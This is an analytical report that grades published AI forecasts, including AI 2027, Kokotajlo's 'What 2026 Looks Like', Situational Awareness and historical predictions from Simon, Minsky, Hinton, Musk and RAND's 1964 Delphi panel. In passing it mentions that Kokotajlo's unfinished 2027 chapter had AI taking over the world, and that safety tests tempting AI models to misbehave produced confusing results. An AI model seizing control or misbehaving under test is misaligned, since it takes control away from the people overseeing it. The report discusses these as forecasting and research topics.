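The authors judged the chapter on early 2026, about coding, "very on-point", and the one on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In that chapter the Chinese government nationalises AI research and directs most new chips to one site. The authors are not China experts but think they would have heard if this had happened. Some details around it held up. The story puts the best Chinese company about six months behind, and the authors estimate a gap of about seven. The chapter also describes OpenBrain as secure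 against top criminal hackers, a standard the authors doubt OpenAI or Anthropic has reached.

### What outsiders found

The person who extracted 53 predictions works on AI in Hamburg and has no connection to the authors. AI agents collect evidence on each prediction, and the tracker's owner manually approves every status change. The tally in April 2026 was as follows:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
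| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The top three rows add up to 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, but this is not a hit rate, because a prediction that is "on track" has not come true yet. None of the six labels means "false", so a missed deadline, such as the one for the SWE-bench score, can only count as "behind". If "confirmed" counts as a hit and "behind" as a miss, 18 of the 44 testable predictions (41%) have an outcome. The other 26 are impressions of which way things are heading, though some may not have been due yet.

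The tracker's owner sees risks arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Benchmark scores are behind AI 2027's schedule, while AI hacking and the Pentagon's involvement with AI companies are ahead of it. This may be partly because of how the predictions are worded. Benchmark predictions give numbers, so it is clear when they are late, but a prediction that governments will grow more involved is easier to satisfy.

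FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), also from April, compares passages from the storyline with events but gives no score, because its author considers a story hard to evaluate for accuracy. In the storyline, the US Department of Defense expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, and officials later sideline people sympathetic to AI safety. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. FutureSearch considers these parallels unnerving, but the match is loose, because OpenBrain is on good terms with the government at that stage, while Anthropic was in open conflict with it.

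The clearest parallel between AI 2027 and real events is in hacking. In the scenario, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch matches this to Agent-1, which would make the event a few months late. The Hamburg tracker matches it to Agent-2, the far stronger hacker of early 2027, which would make it about a year early. Both readings are defensible, and the scenario gives no threshold that would settle which is right.

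FutureSearch is not a neutral judge either, since it was the most cautious contributor to the original forecast. After the review, the reviewer moved their own forecast for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published the same month, moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reviewer agrees with the authors' August grading that China has played a much smaller part than in the story.

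### Should authors grade themselves?

*AI 2027* was graded by its own writers, and the obvious objection is that they chose, after the fact, which sentences counted, how to read them and what cutoff date to use. In their favour, they published their estimates in a spreadsheet, disclosed the faulty curve, and gave themselves a very low mark on the research speed-up when a more generous reading was available. They also know what they meant, which helps in grading a claim such as the $1 trillion valuation but can also let them reinterpret a wrong prediction as a right one.

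The authors also use the grades in their own forecasting, which is a further problem. In August, Kokotajlo noted that the 75% pace gave roughly the same date for automated coding as three other methods, and this made him slightly more confident. But the same small group had chosen the inputs to all four. The authors conceded that their existing views might have biased their choices, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Agreement between the methods would be better evidence if outsiders had supplied some of the inputs.

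### What a pace can show

True-or-false scoring gives the same mark to a prediction that came true four months late and one that will never come true. The $500 billion valuation and the nationalisation of Chinese AI research were both wrong on the storyline's dates, but only the valuation had been reached by the end of the year. A pace of 44% preserves that difference and helps estimate when later steps might come. An estimate that events are moving at about two-thirds of the predicted speed is more useful to a policymaker than a list of missed deadlines.

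Unlike true-or-false scores, the multiplier can hardly ever refute a storyline. Almost any story in which AI scores, revenue and investment rise will get a positive pace, because these things have been rising for years. The authors' method includes a check for whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it sets no threshold for deciding this. A pace is also meaningless for claims that are not steps along a path, such as how far ahead the leading company is.

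A good pace so far is also weak evidence about the disputed part of the scenario. AI 2027 says that its forecasts through 2026 rely heavily on extending existing trends, and that its uncertainty grows substantially after that, when AI begins to speed up its own development. Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect slower progress make similar predictions until AI is already very powerful. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence could distinguish the two views before then, and the post now says that their predictions do not diverge "much". Lifland is right, because a growing speed-up in AI research would help distinguish them, but that speed-up is the quantity AI 2027's authors can measure least well.

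Several more claims can be graded at the end of December 2026. AI 2027 has the stock market rising 30% that year, 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington, and OpenBrain earning $35 billion. The stock market claim doesn't specify an index. The $35 billion is revenue for the whole year, while the $55 billion that the authors' February post gives for the leading company is an annualised rate at the end of the year. Comparing a company's December rate with the $35 billion would make the forecast look far too low.

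| Audit question | The storyline as a whole | Its numerical claims for 2025 | Superhuman-coder forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive? | Yes, the two endings are | Yes, each is true or false | Yes, it arrives in one year |
| Exhaustive? | No | Yes | Yes, with a tail after 2050 |
| Date and resolver fixed? | Dates, no resolver | Dates, no resolver | Definition, no resolver |
| Probabilities? | None | None | Medians and 80% intervals |
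| Resolution rate | Undefined | 3 of the 5 main items | Undefined |

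## Two earlier storylines: What 2026 Looks Like and Situational Awareness

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, posted an earlier storyline, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It describes AI year by year from 2022 to 2026, a period that is now almost over. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, with dated forecasts running into the 2030s. Several people have graded each text, and they disagree about what the texts claim almost as often as about whether the claims came true.

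### What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* one year at a time, imagining 2022, then assuming it had happened and imagining 2023, and so on. He gave no probabilities and fully expected events to diverge quickly from the story. He wrote that anyone who held this divergence against him should first show an equally detailed story that they wrote in 2021. This is a reasonable demand, because a list of correct predictions means little without a rival forecast to compare it with.

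Three people have published assessments, and the table draws on all of them. Spicer (2025) graded the chapters for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*. Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* went through all five chapters with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and so is not a neutral judge, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed exceptions.

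| Year | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Programmers build the first libraries for chaining prompts together | LangChain, one such library, launched that October | True |
| 2023 | Revenue can repay training costs within about a year | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion | True |
| 2023 | The biggest models have half a trillion parameters and take a year to train | OpenAI did not publish these figures for GPT-4 | Unclear |
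| 2024 | Nobody trains anything substantially bigger | Some companies did, though many turned to efficiency | Disputed |
| 2024 | Chatbot growth slows and the hype fades | ChatGPT's user numbers kept multiplying | False |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | The shortage got worse | False |
| 2024 | America and China fight over chips with export controls | The controls began in late 2022 | Disputed |
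| 2024 | AI-driven propaganda fills American politics | Far less than he feared, as far as anyone can tell | Probably false |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Meta's Cicero did well in 2022 | Three years early |
| 2025 | Companies make models run longer instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models became standard | True |
| 2025 | Safety tests that tempt AI to misbehave give confusing results | This happened often | True |
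| 2025 | AI mostly writes a popular post on the forum LessWrong | Neither Collier nor Kokotajlo could recall one | Unclear |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do useful work | They do | True |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | At least that many | True, if too low |
| 2026 | The internet splits into four ideological territories | It did not | False |

Some claims are easy to overlook, such as the one Kokotajlo makes in passing when he says that political campaigns use AI heavily "in the lead-up to Harris' election" in 2024. He was wrong if he meant that Kamala Harris would win, but right, and impressively so for 2021, if he meant only that she would run. Spicer quotes the passage for its prediction about vaccine hesitancy instead.

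"What 2026 Looks Like" was published without its planned ending. In a comment written after ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo said that AI took over the world in his unfinished chapter for 2027. He worried that readers who expected slow progress had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading. A good grade for the published chapters is therefore weak evidence about the ending he had in mind.

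### Grading 35 claims in an hour

Spicer copied out anything in the first three chapters that looked like a meaningful prediction. For example, he recorded "The hype is building" as a claim that hype was building in 2022. He then spent about an hour judging the predictions, mostly by intuition, with a quick search where he was unsure.

| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
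| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Spicer added up the last two columns incorrectly, giving totals of 8 and 6. With the correct sums, 26 of the 35 claims have a clear verdict, a resolution rate of 74%, and 19 of those 26 were right. The share judged right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect for forecasts further ahead.

He also scored each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and multiplied the two. The product averaged 3.37, compared with 2.50 for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov in an earlier study. Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair, since Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. The formula also rewards boldness as well as accuracy, so a near miss on a claim of the highest difficulty scores 5, while a correct claim that experts already agreed on scores 4.

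Spicer tried having an AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, do the job without web access. The model's correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. It also merged separate claims and graded a claim that it had wrongly dated to 2030, but it found two predictions that Spicer had missed.

The human graders disagreed as well. Spicer put "we don't see anything substantially bigger" among the most impressive predictions for 2024, while Collier listed it as something that didn't happen. Much depends on what counts as "substantially" bigger. Kokotajlo had put the year's largest training run at about 5×10²⁵ calculations. Spicer first compared this with a Chinese model, DeepSeek's V3, which used about a fourteenth of that. A commenter then pointed him to xAI's Grok-2, which used about 3×10²⁵, only 1.4 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. If Grok-2 was typical of the year's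 largest runs, Spicer's verdict is better.

The export controls are a similar case. Alexander counts them as an error because they came in 2022, not 2024. But Kokotajlo wrote only that the two countries "are in a full-on chip battle now", which was true in 2024 regardless of when the battle began. Collier gives him credit for it.

### How Kokotajlo graded himself

Kokotajlo told Collier that events had followed the story more closely than he expected, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He had reasoned from one obvious next step to another, from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves before answering, then to agents. He called groups of cooperating models "bureaucracies".

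He was harder on himself about how agents would be built. He had thought developers would create them by training language models on games, starting with Diplomacy, and he now calls that "totally wrong". Companies used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He had also expected people to play video games with their assistants, but had not worked out how expensive it is for a model to process video, or how little extra revenue it would bring. The grade for this part of the story therefore depends on whether the grader is scoring when useful agents arrived, which he got right, or how they were built, which he got wrong.

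His biggest miss was on propaganda, and his assessment of that prediction has changed. In early 2025, replying to Spicer, he joked that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's Truth Social might mean things were "basically on track". In the interview he said the prediction had failed, because political groups had not sorted themselves into separate technologies and AI had not driven what sorting there was. But he also said the true effect might be as large as he had predicted or close to nothing, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. On that view, the prediction can't be clearly scored now and may never be.

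Kokotajlo declined to grade the claim about chip factories precisely because he had not put numbers on it. Spicer and Collier both marked it wrong. Spicer counted seven factories that opened between 2022 and 2024, none of them able to make the most advanced chips. Collier argued more broadly that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical projects take. Kokotajlo rejected this, pointing out that he had not predicted robots everywhere and had expected self-driving cars to be slow.

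Another prediction was half right. Kokotajlo expected companies to make chatbots deny having feelings at first, then move towards more interesting answers because users got bored. Chatbots did deny having feelings and later softened those denials, but he now thinks he gave market forces too much weight.

When Collier asked how far this record should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*, he answered "not zero, but not infinite", which seems right. *AI 2027* covers a shorter time than the 2021 story but more technological change. The 2021 story shows that he understood where language models were going, which few people did at the time, but it doesn't test his views on an intelligence explosion.

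### Four graders of *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner argued that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. He reached this date in the essay's opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Computing power for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year, and better algorithms added about the same. Further gains came from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step or use tools.

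Nathan Delisle audited this arithmetic in June 2025 using public data and found that they roughly supported the pace. In March 2026 another reader used Anthropic's Claude to check the essay's main claims and Google's Gemini to criticise the drafts. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which appeared around the middle of the year, gave eight verdicts: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Its author estimates that AI wrote more than 30% of the text. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that the technical forecasts had mostly held up but the political ones mostly had not.

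| Claim | Delisle, June 2025 | Two-year scorecard, 2026 | Dubach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms improve on trend | Roughly supported | On track | Broadly supported |
| AI revenue reaches $100 billion | Several months behind | Behind, but not among the eight verdicts | Google had not reached it |
| Open models fade as American firms guard their secrets | Not assessed | Wrong | Wrong about how China would catch up |
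| The US government runs an AGI project by 2027/28 | Not assessed | Open | Unfulfilled so far |

These graders began by extracting different claims from the essay. The scorecard's claim about computing covers two sources of growth, which together multiply effective computing power by 10,000 over four years. Delisle also assigned half an order of magnitude a year to unhobbling, which raises the figure to a million. Dubach reads the essay as forecasting a factor of about 100,000.

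The results also depend on the starting date. Delisle started the trend for training runs at GPT-4's release in March 2023, but Aschenbrenner's own table of training clusters starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. Starting seven months earlier roughly doubles the forecast for any given date. With Delisle's start date, xAI's Grok 3 was well ahead of the forecast and Claude Opus 4 was at a little over half of it. With the earlier date, Grok 3 would be roughly on schedule and Claude Opus 4 would be at less than a third of the forecast.

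Delisle's estimates for the other two sources are so wide that the forecast could hardly fail. He put growth from better algorithms at 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, and growth from unhobbling at 0.2 to 0.9. Half an order of magnitude falls within both ranges, but so would a much slower or faster pace.

The scorecard also made small changes to the wording of claims. Aschenbrenner wrote that by 2025/26 AI would "outpace many college graduates". The scorecard changed this to models outpacing college graduates "across knowledge work" and marked it on track, based mainly on benchmark scores. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), which came out of a group reading of the essay, judged the original sentence clearly true of homework and exams and ambiguous otherwise.

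The only prediction the scorecard marks wrong is that open models would fade, and its author expected readers to contest that verdict. Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. A narrower reading of the prediction, that the very best models would stay proprietary, was still true. The author graded the broader reading because the essay's advice to lock down AI companies depends on it. The author also said in advance, as few graders do, that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the question.

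The four graders are also not independent. The scorecard cites Delisle for its verdict on computing and the March review for its revenue figure, so agreement among the graders is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The $100 billion forecast

The March 2026 review called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. It said he had predicted a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $100 billion by mid-2026, and that the best figure so far was $60 billion. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July. Whether that makes the forecast correct depends on whose revenue Aschenbrenner meant.

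In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he asks when "a big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)" will reach that run rate from AI, and gets mid-2026 by "very naively extrapolating". This is a claim about one company. In the chapter's opening summary, he writes more loosely that "companies like Google or Microsoft" will get there by about 2026. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he writes that AI will bring in more than $100 billion in "annual revenues for big tech companies" by 2025/2026. He doesn't add different companies' revenues together in any of these passages.

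The mid-2026 date that Situational Awareness gives for a $100 billion run rate doesn't quite follow from its premises. It assumed a run rate of $10 billion in early 2025 and a doubling every six months, which gives $80 billion in mid-2026 and $100 billion around September. If the same doubling starts from the last figure available at the time, OpenAI's $2 billion in February 2024, the run rate reaches $100 billion only in December 2026.

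Anthropic's actual revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $47 billion in May 2026 and over $65 billion at the end of July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026). It reached $81 billion on 31 October, according to a company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $55 billion at the end of March and $105 billion in August. Axios (2026) gave a higher combined figure, about $120 billion in late July.

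| Whose revenue? | Evidence | By mid-2026 | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One established giant | Google was below $100 billion in Dubach's review | False | Not yet due |
| One AI developer | Anthropic: $47 billion in May, $81 billion in October | False | Not yet due, but close |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | $55 billion in March, $105 billion to $120 billion by July or August | True only if July counts | True |
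| The whole generative AI market | About $175 billion in June | True | True |

If the forecast refers to OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, whether it came true depends on a difference of a few weeks. You and Bye estimate that this revenue had a doubling time of around four months after March, which would put it at about $92 billion on 30 June. The total is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

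The March review's $60 billion was close to this combined figure. No single AI developer was then much above $25 billion. A commenter objected that being off by less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially before April, and the reviewer softened the wording. The objection was a good one, because at Aschenbrenner's doubling rate, $60 billion at the end of March becomes $100 billion in mid-August. The review had called the forecast the clearest miss, but by its own figure, revenue was about six weeks behind the forecast.

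Even so, "false" is the right verdict for mid-2026, because the passage that gives the date is about one large company, and no company was near $100 billion. The reviewer reached that verdict too early and used a figure that suited a different reading of the forecast. Aschenbrenner's underlying argument held up better. He used the forecast to show that revenue would be large enough to justify enormous investment, and for that the industry's total matters more than any one firm's.

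If Anthropic keeps growing as it did from July to October, it will reach a $100 billion revenue run rate in late January 2027, although Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, notes that the company has warned of much slower growth. The wording "annual revenues" sets a stricter test, since Anthropic will take in far less than $100 billion over 2026 as a whole.

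| Audit question | *What 2026 looks like* | *Situational Awareness* |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive? | Yes, claim by claim | Yes, once the reader settles what each claim means |
| Exhaustive? | No, it is one storyline | No, it is one storyline |
| Date and resolver fixed? | A year for each chapter, no resolver | Dates for many claims, no resolver |
| Probabilities? | None | None, only words such as "plausibly" |
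| Resolution rate | 26 of 35 for 2022 to 2024, by Spicer's grading | Undefined for the scorecard's eight claims, none of which had passed a deadline |

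## Predictions of AI breakthroughs since the 1950s

Before they could score the storylines, graders had to decide which sentences counted as claims. The best-known AI predictions should be easier to judge because each is a single sentence with a deadline. Most of the deadlines have passed, some half a century ago.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were pioneers of AI who had helped write a program that found proofs of theorems in logic. On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, and Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the talk as joint work. It contains four forecasts for the next ten years:

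- A computer will be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

The chess forecast failed. According to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, the best programs of 1968 were well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the title was not at stake, and no computer has held it. A strict grader could void the forecast, since the championship is a contest for humans.

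The theorem forecast had also failed by 1967, but whether a computer has since proved an important theorem depends on what counts as "important". In 1996, a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a 60-year-old problem in algebra. A more important result, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

It is unclear whether the music forecast came true. Simon never said how many critics would have to approve of a computer's music, or how strongly, and he mentioned in the same talk that a competent judge had already found a computer's compositions "aesthetically interesting".

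Psychological theories did not generally become computer programs. The forecast's exact wording matters because Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it only as far as "qualitative statements". A grader using that version could have marked the forecast true when it was made, since many psychological theories were already qualitative statements.

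Simon added that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation that reviewed early AI forecasts, found his meaning unclear and noted that he gave no explicit timeline. This was his boldest claim, but nobody can mark it wrong without a date.

### Minsky, Hinton and Musk

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about a robot called Shakey. It quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years", or between November 1973 and November 1978. No such machine existed by then, so the prediction was false. But Minsky insisted that *Life* had misquoted him, which makes the prediction doubtful evidence about his judgement.

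Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in late 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. By late 2021 some programs matched radiologists at narrow tasks, such as finding breast cancer on mammograms, but none could read the full range of scans. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

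His ten-year extension has now run out too, but it is less clear whether that forecast was right. AI models have improved greatly since 2021, and hospitals still employ radiologists. A grader would have to decide which scans to test, which radiologists to compare the models with, and whether the job includes talking to surgeons and patients.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". If that means better than the best person at every kind of mental work, it had not happened by 31 December 2025. Even in November 2026, Hong found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. If "smarter" means better exam results, the prediction could count as correct, since models already outscored most people on many exams. The first reading seems more natural, because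 "any one human" includes the experts in every field.

| Prediction | Due | Verdict at the deadline | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | November 1967 | False | Computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: important theorem | November 1967 | False | Done, by 1996 or by 2026 |
| Simon and Newell: admired music | November 1967 | Unclear | Still a matter of taste |
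| Simon and Newell: psychology as programs | November 1967 | False | Still false |
| *Life*, quoting Minsky: average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | False | Depends on the definition |
| Hinton: better than radiologists | Late 2021 | False | Unclear at ten years |
| Musk: smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | False | Still false on the stricter reading |

Six of the seven predictions have a clear verdict, a resolution rate of 86%. All six were false, so the hit rate is zero. None gave a numerical probability, so a Brier score can't be calculated. Hinton's "completely obvious" and Musk's "probably" suggest very different levels of confidence, but both count equally as misses in the hit rate.

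### What 95 dated predictions can show

Seven famous predictions are a poor sample of all those made about AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger sample of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had collected them from the literature.

Only 95 of the predictions gave a date for AI with human-comparable abilities. Armstrong and Sotala's classification suggests why. Besides timelines, people make conditional predictions (cheap human-level AI would cause mass unemployment), propose plans (scan a brain and simulate it), and make general claims (AI needs a new theory of knowledge), none of which gives a date.

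Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single date. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a group of experts. Phrases such as "during this century" required judgement. In a 2005 prediction, this could mean 2052 if read as a range, or 2100 if read as a deadline.

| | Predictions | Date 16 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
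| Experts | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 (39%) |

Armstrong and Sotala took this as weak evidence for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. A date twenty years off is near enough to make the work seem relevant, but far enough away that the forecaster won't be embarrassed if it proves wrong. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

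Armstrong and Sotala's main conclusion in their 2012 paper was that expert predictions of human-level AI looked the same as both non-expert predictions and 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They found this unsurprising, because experts tend to do well on tasks with quick feedback, and people who predict human-level AI usually get none.

The data support a weaker conclusion than this. With samples of 62 and 33, a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points between the groups could easily go unnoticed. More importantly, how far ahead people place an event does not measure how accurate they are. If one forecaster in 1960 and another in 2010 both predicted an event in twenty years, only the second could still be right.

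The comparison with failed predictions is even weaker. The 15 failed predictions belong to the same set of 95, so some resemblance is automatic. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction that had come due by then was wrong, whoever made it. These predictions therefore have a resolution rate of 100% and a hit rate of zero, and neither figure can separate good forecasters from bad ones.

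A fairer test compares predictions with known outcomes, as Wise (1976) did for Americans' predictions about technology in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it at all. Wise's results support Armstrong and Sotala's view of experts better than their own data do, though his results concern an earlier period and other technologies.

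AI Impacts, which published *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017), later corrected and re-analysed the dataset. It found that researchers working on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, which is evidence against the claim that no group stands out, at least on dates. It also found that people who volunteer predictions in public tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Since the dataset consists largely of public statements, it probably makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

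The joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away also no longer fits expert forecasts. If it were true, the expected date would move about a year later every year. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large surveys a year apart. They also warn that the field still lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration, as it did in 2012.

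Armstrong and Sotala's most useful idea may be their distinction between "grind" and "insight". Managers can estimate how long a large but familiar job will take, whereas nobody knows when a new idea will arrive. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, whose age they thought hinted that a solution was probably not imminent, though they stressed that any such estimate was very uncertain. The proof came 14 years later. A forecast that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed treats the problem as pure grind, and Armstrong and Sotala say its author has to show that no insight is missing.

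### RAND's panel of 1964

At least one early study avoided several of these problems. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, asked experts to name the year by which each event on a list had a 50% chance of happening. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered, 42 of whom were RAND staff or consultants. The experts formed six panels, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war.

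The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and never debate face to face. After each round, the organisers sent the experts a summary of the answers, with some of the reasons, and invited them to reconsider. There were four rounds, about two months apart.

Gordon and Helmer's automation chart lists events in order of median date. Their text gives exact years for some of these events, so the median dates of the others must fall between those years.

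| AI event | Median year for a 50% chance | Verdict at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translator with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | False |
| Widespread automatic decisions in management and national planning | 1979 | Unclear |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Between 1979 and 1990 | Unclear |
| Widespread robot refuse collectors, household servants and sewer inspectors | Between 1979 and 1990 | False |
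| Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | False |
| People extending their intelligence by linking brain and computer | 2010 or 2020, depending on the panel | False |

Four of the six predictions were clearly false. Good machine translation did arrive in the following century, and the strongest current models, which can read English questions and diagrams, would very probably pass the IQ test. Household robots remain rare. The other two predictions are unclear because they describe gradual changes with no threshold. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had asked for specific dates for such changes, and thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

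The IQ item shows both the value and the danger of the method. The organisers clarified the wording twice, eventually specifying that the machine need only answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The middle half of the panel's answers ranged from 1985 to 2025 in the second-to-last set and from 1984 to 2000 in the last. Such machines appeared within the earlier range but after the final one. Across the whole study, discussion by questionnaire shrank the ranges to about five-eighths of their original width, a sign of growing agreement that is easy to mistake for accuracy.

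Because the panel gave probabilities, a grader can do more than count misses. A forecast of 50% by 1990 gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens, so it is of little use on its own. But Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which people were 90% sure, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. For the IQ machine, that ratio turns 26 years into about 47, or 2011. No such machine existed then, and a failed 90% forecast scores 0.81 under the short formula. The ratio comes from many different items, so 2011 is only an estimate of the panel's 90% year, but it suggests that the panel was overconfident as well as optimistic.

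Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own retrospective, is more favourable. She counts automated translators among the predictions that came true, without checking when the panel had expected them. She also notes that the panel underestimated population growth, expecting 8 billion people by 2100 when there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports that contributors to a later Delphi study, conducted in 1969, found their own forecasts over-optimistic when asked to review them, and that many had become thoroughly disillusioned.

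### Which predictions people remember

The RAND study's main advantage is that it published its whole list of predictions before anyone knew the results. Famous predictions come to our attention after someone notices that they failed. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 people with one missed deadline each, and all but one had expected things too soon. Because the list includes only misses, its failure rate is 100% by design, and its compilers say it is a sample, not a census.

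A second version of Keenable's list, which counts every statement, has 44 misses from 30 people. Musk made six of them, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky three, and seven others two each, so nine people produced 23 of the 44, just over half. The list therefore reflects who makes many public forecasts more than it reflects AI researchers in general.

Predictions also change as people recall them. A contemporary quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalls Simon making the chess forecast in 1956, in his inaugural address as the society's president. The published record dates the speech to a banquet in 1957, while AGIRecord counts from its publication in 1958. These versions give three different deadlines. The difference does not matter for chess, but it could easily matter for a forecast that came true within months of its deadline. Open Philanthropy concluded that the years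 from 1956 to 1973 were a peak of hype, but that people commonly exaggerate the hype implied by the best-known predictions.

In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer could fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. Armstrong and Sotala describe this in one place as a 30% pass rate by 2000 and in another as AI passing the Turing test by 2000. The 30% is the success rate Turing predicted for the computer, not his confidence in the prediction, so it can't be used as the probability in a Brier score.

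Many failed predictions came true later than forecast. In *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, Kahn (2024) recalls that Gilbert Burck, a *Fortune* writer, thought computers would "doubtless" be mass-producing popular tunes in about twenty years. Kahn judged him off by at least a factor of three, which gives a pace multiplier (predicted time divided by actual time) of at most 0.33. The chess forecast, which took 40 years to come true instead of ten, gets 0.25. Programs now produce songs on request, so a grader who ignored the deadline would mark Burck right.

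The fairest record has two scores for each prediction, one at its deadline and one today. The score at the deadline determines whether the forecaster was right, since a business that had planned for computer-made hits in 1984 would have lost its money. The score today shows whether the forecaster had the right idea about what machines could eventually do, and on that Simon and Newell look much better than they did in 1967. Predictions of a collapse in AI funding and lists of predictions published every January need the same two scores.

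| Audit question | Seven famous predictions | Armstrong and Sotala's 95 | RAND's AI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive? | Yes, each is true or false | Yes, one date each | Yes, each happens by its date or not |
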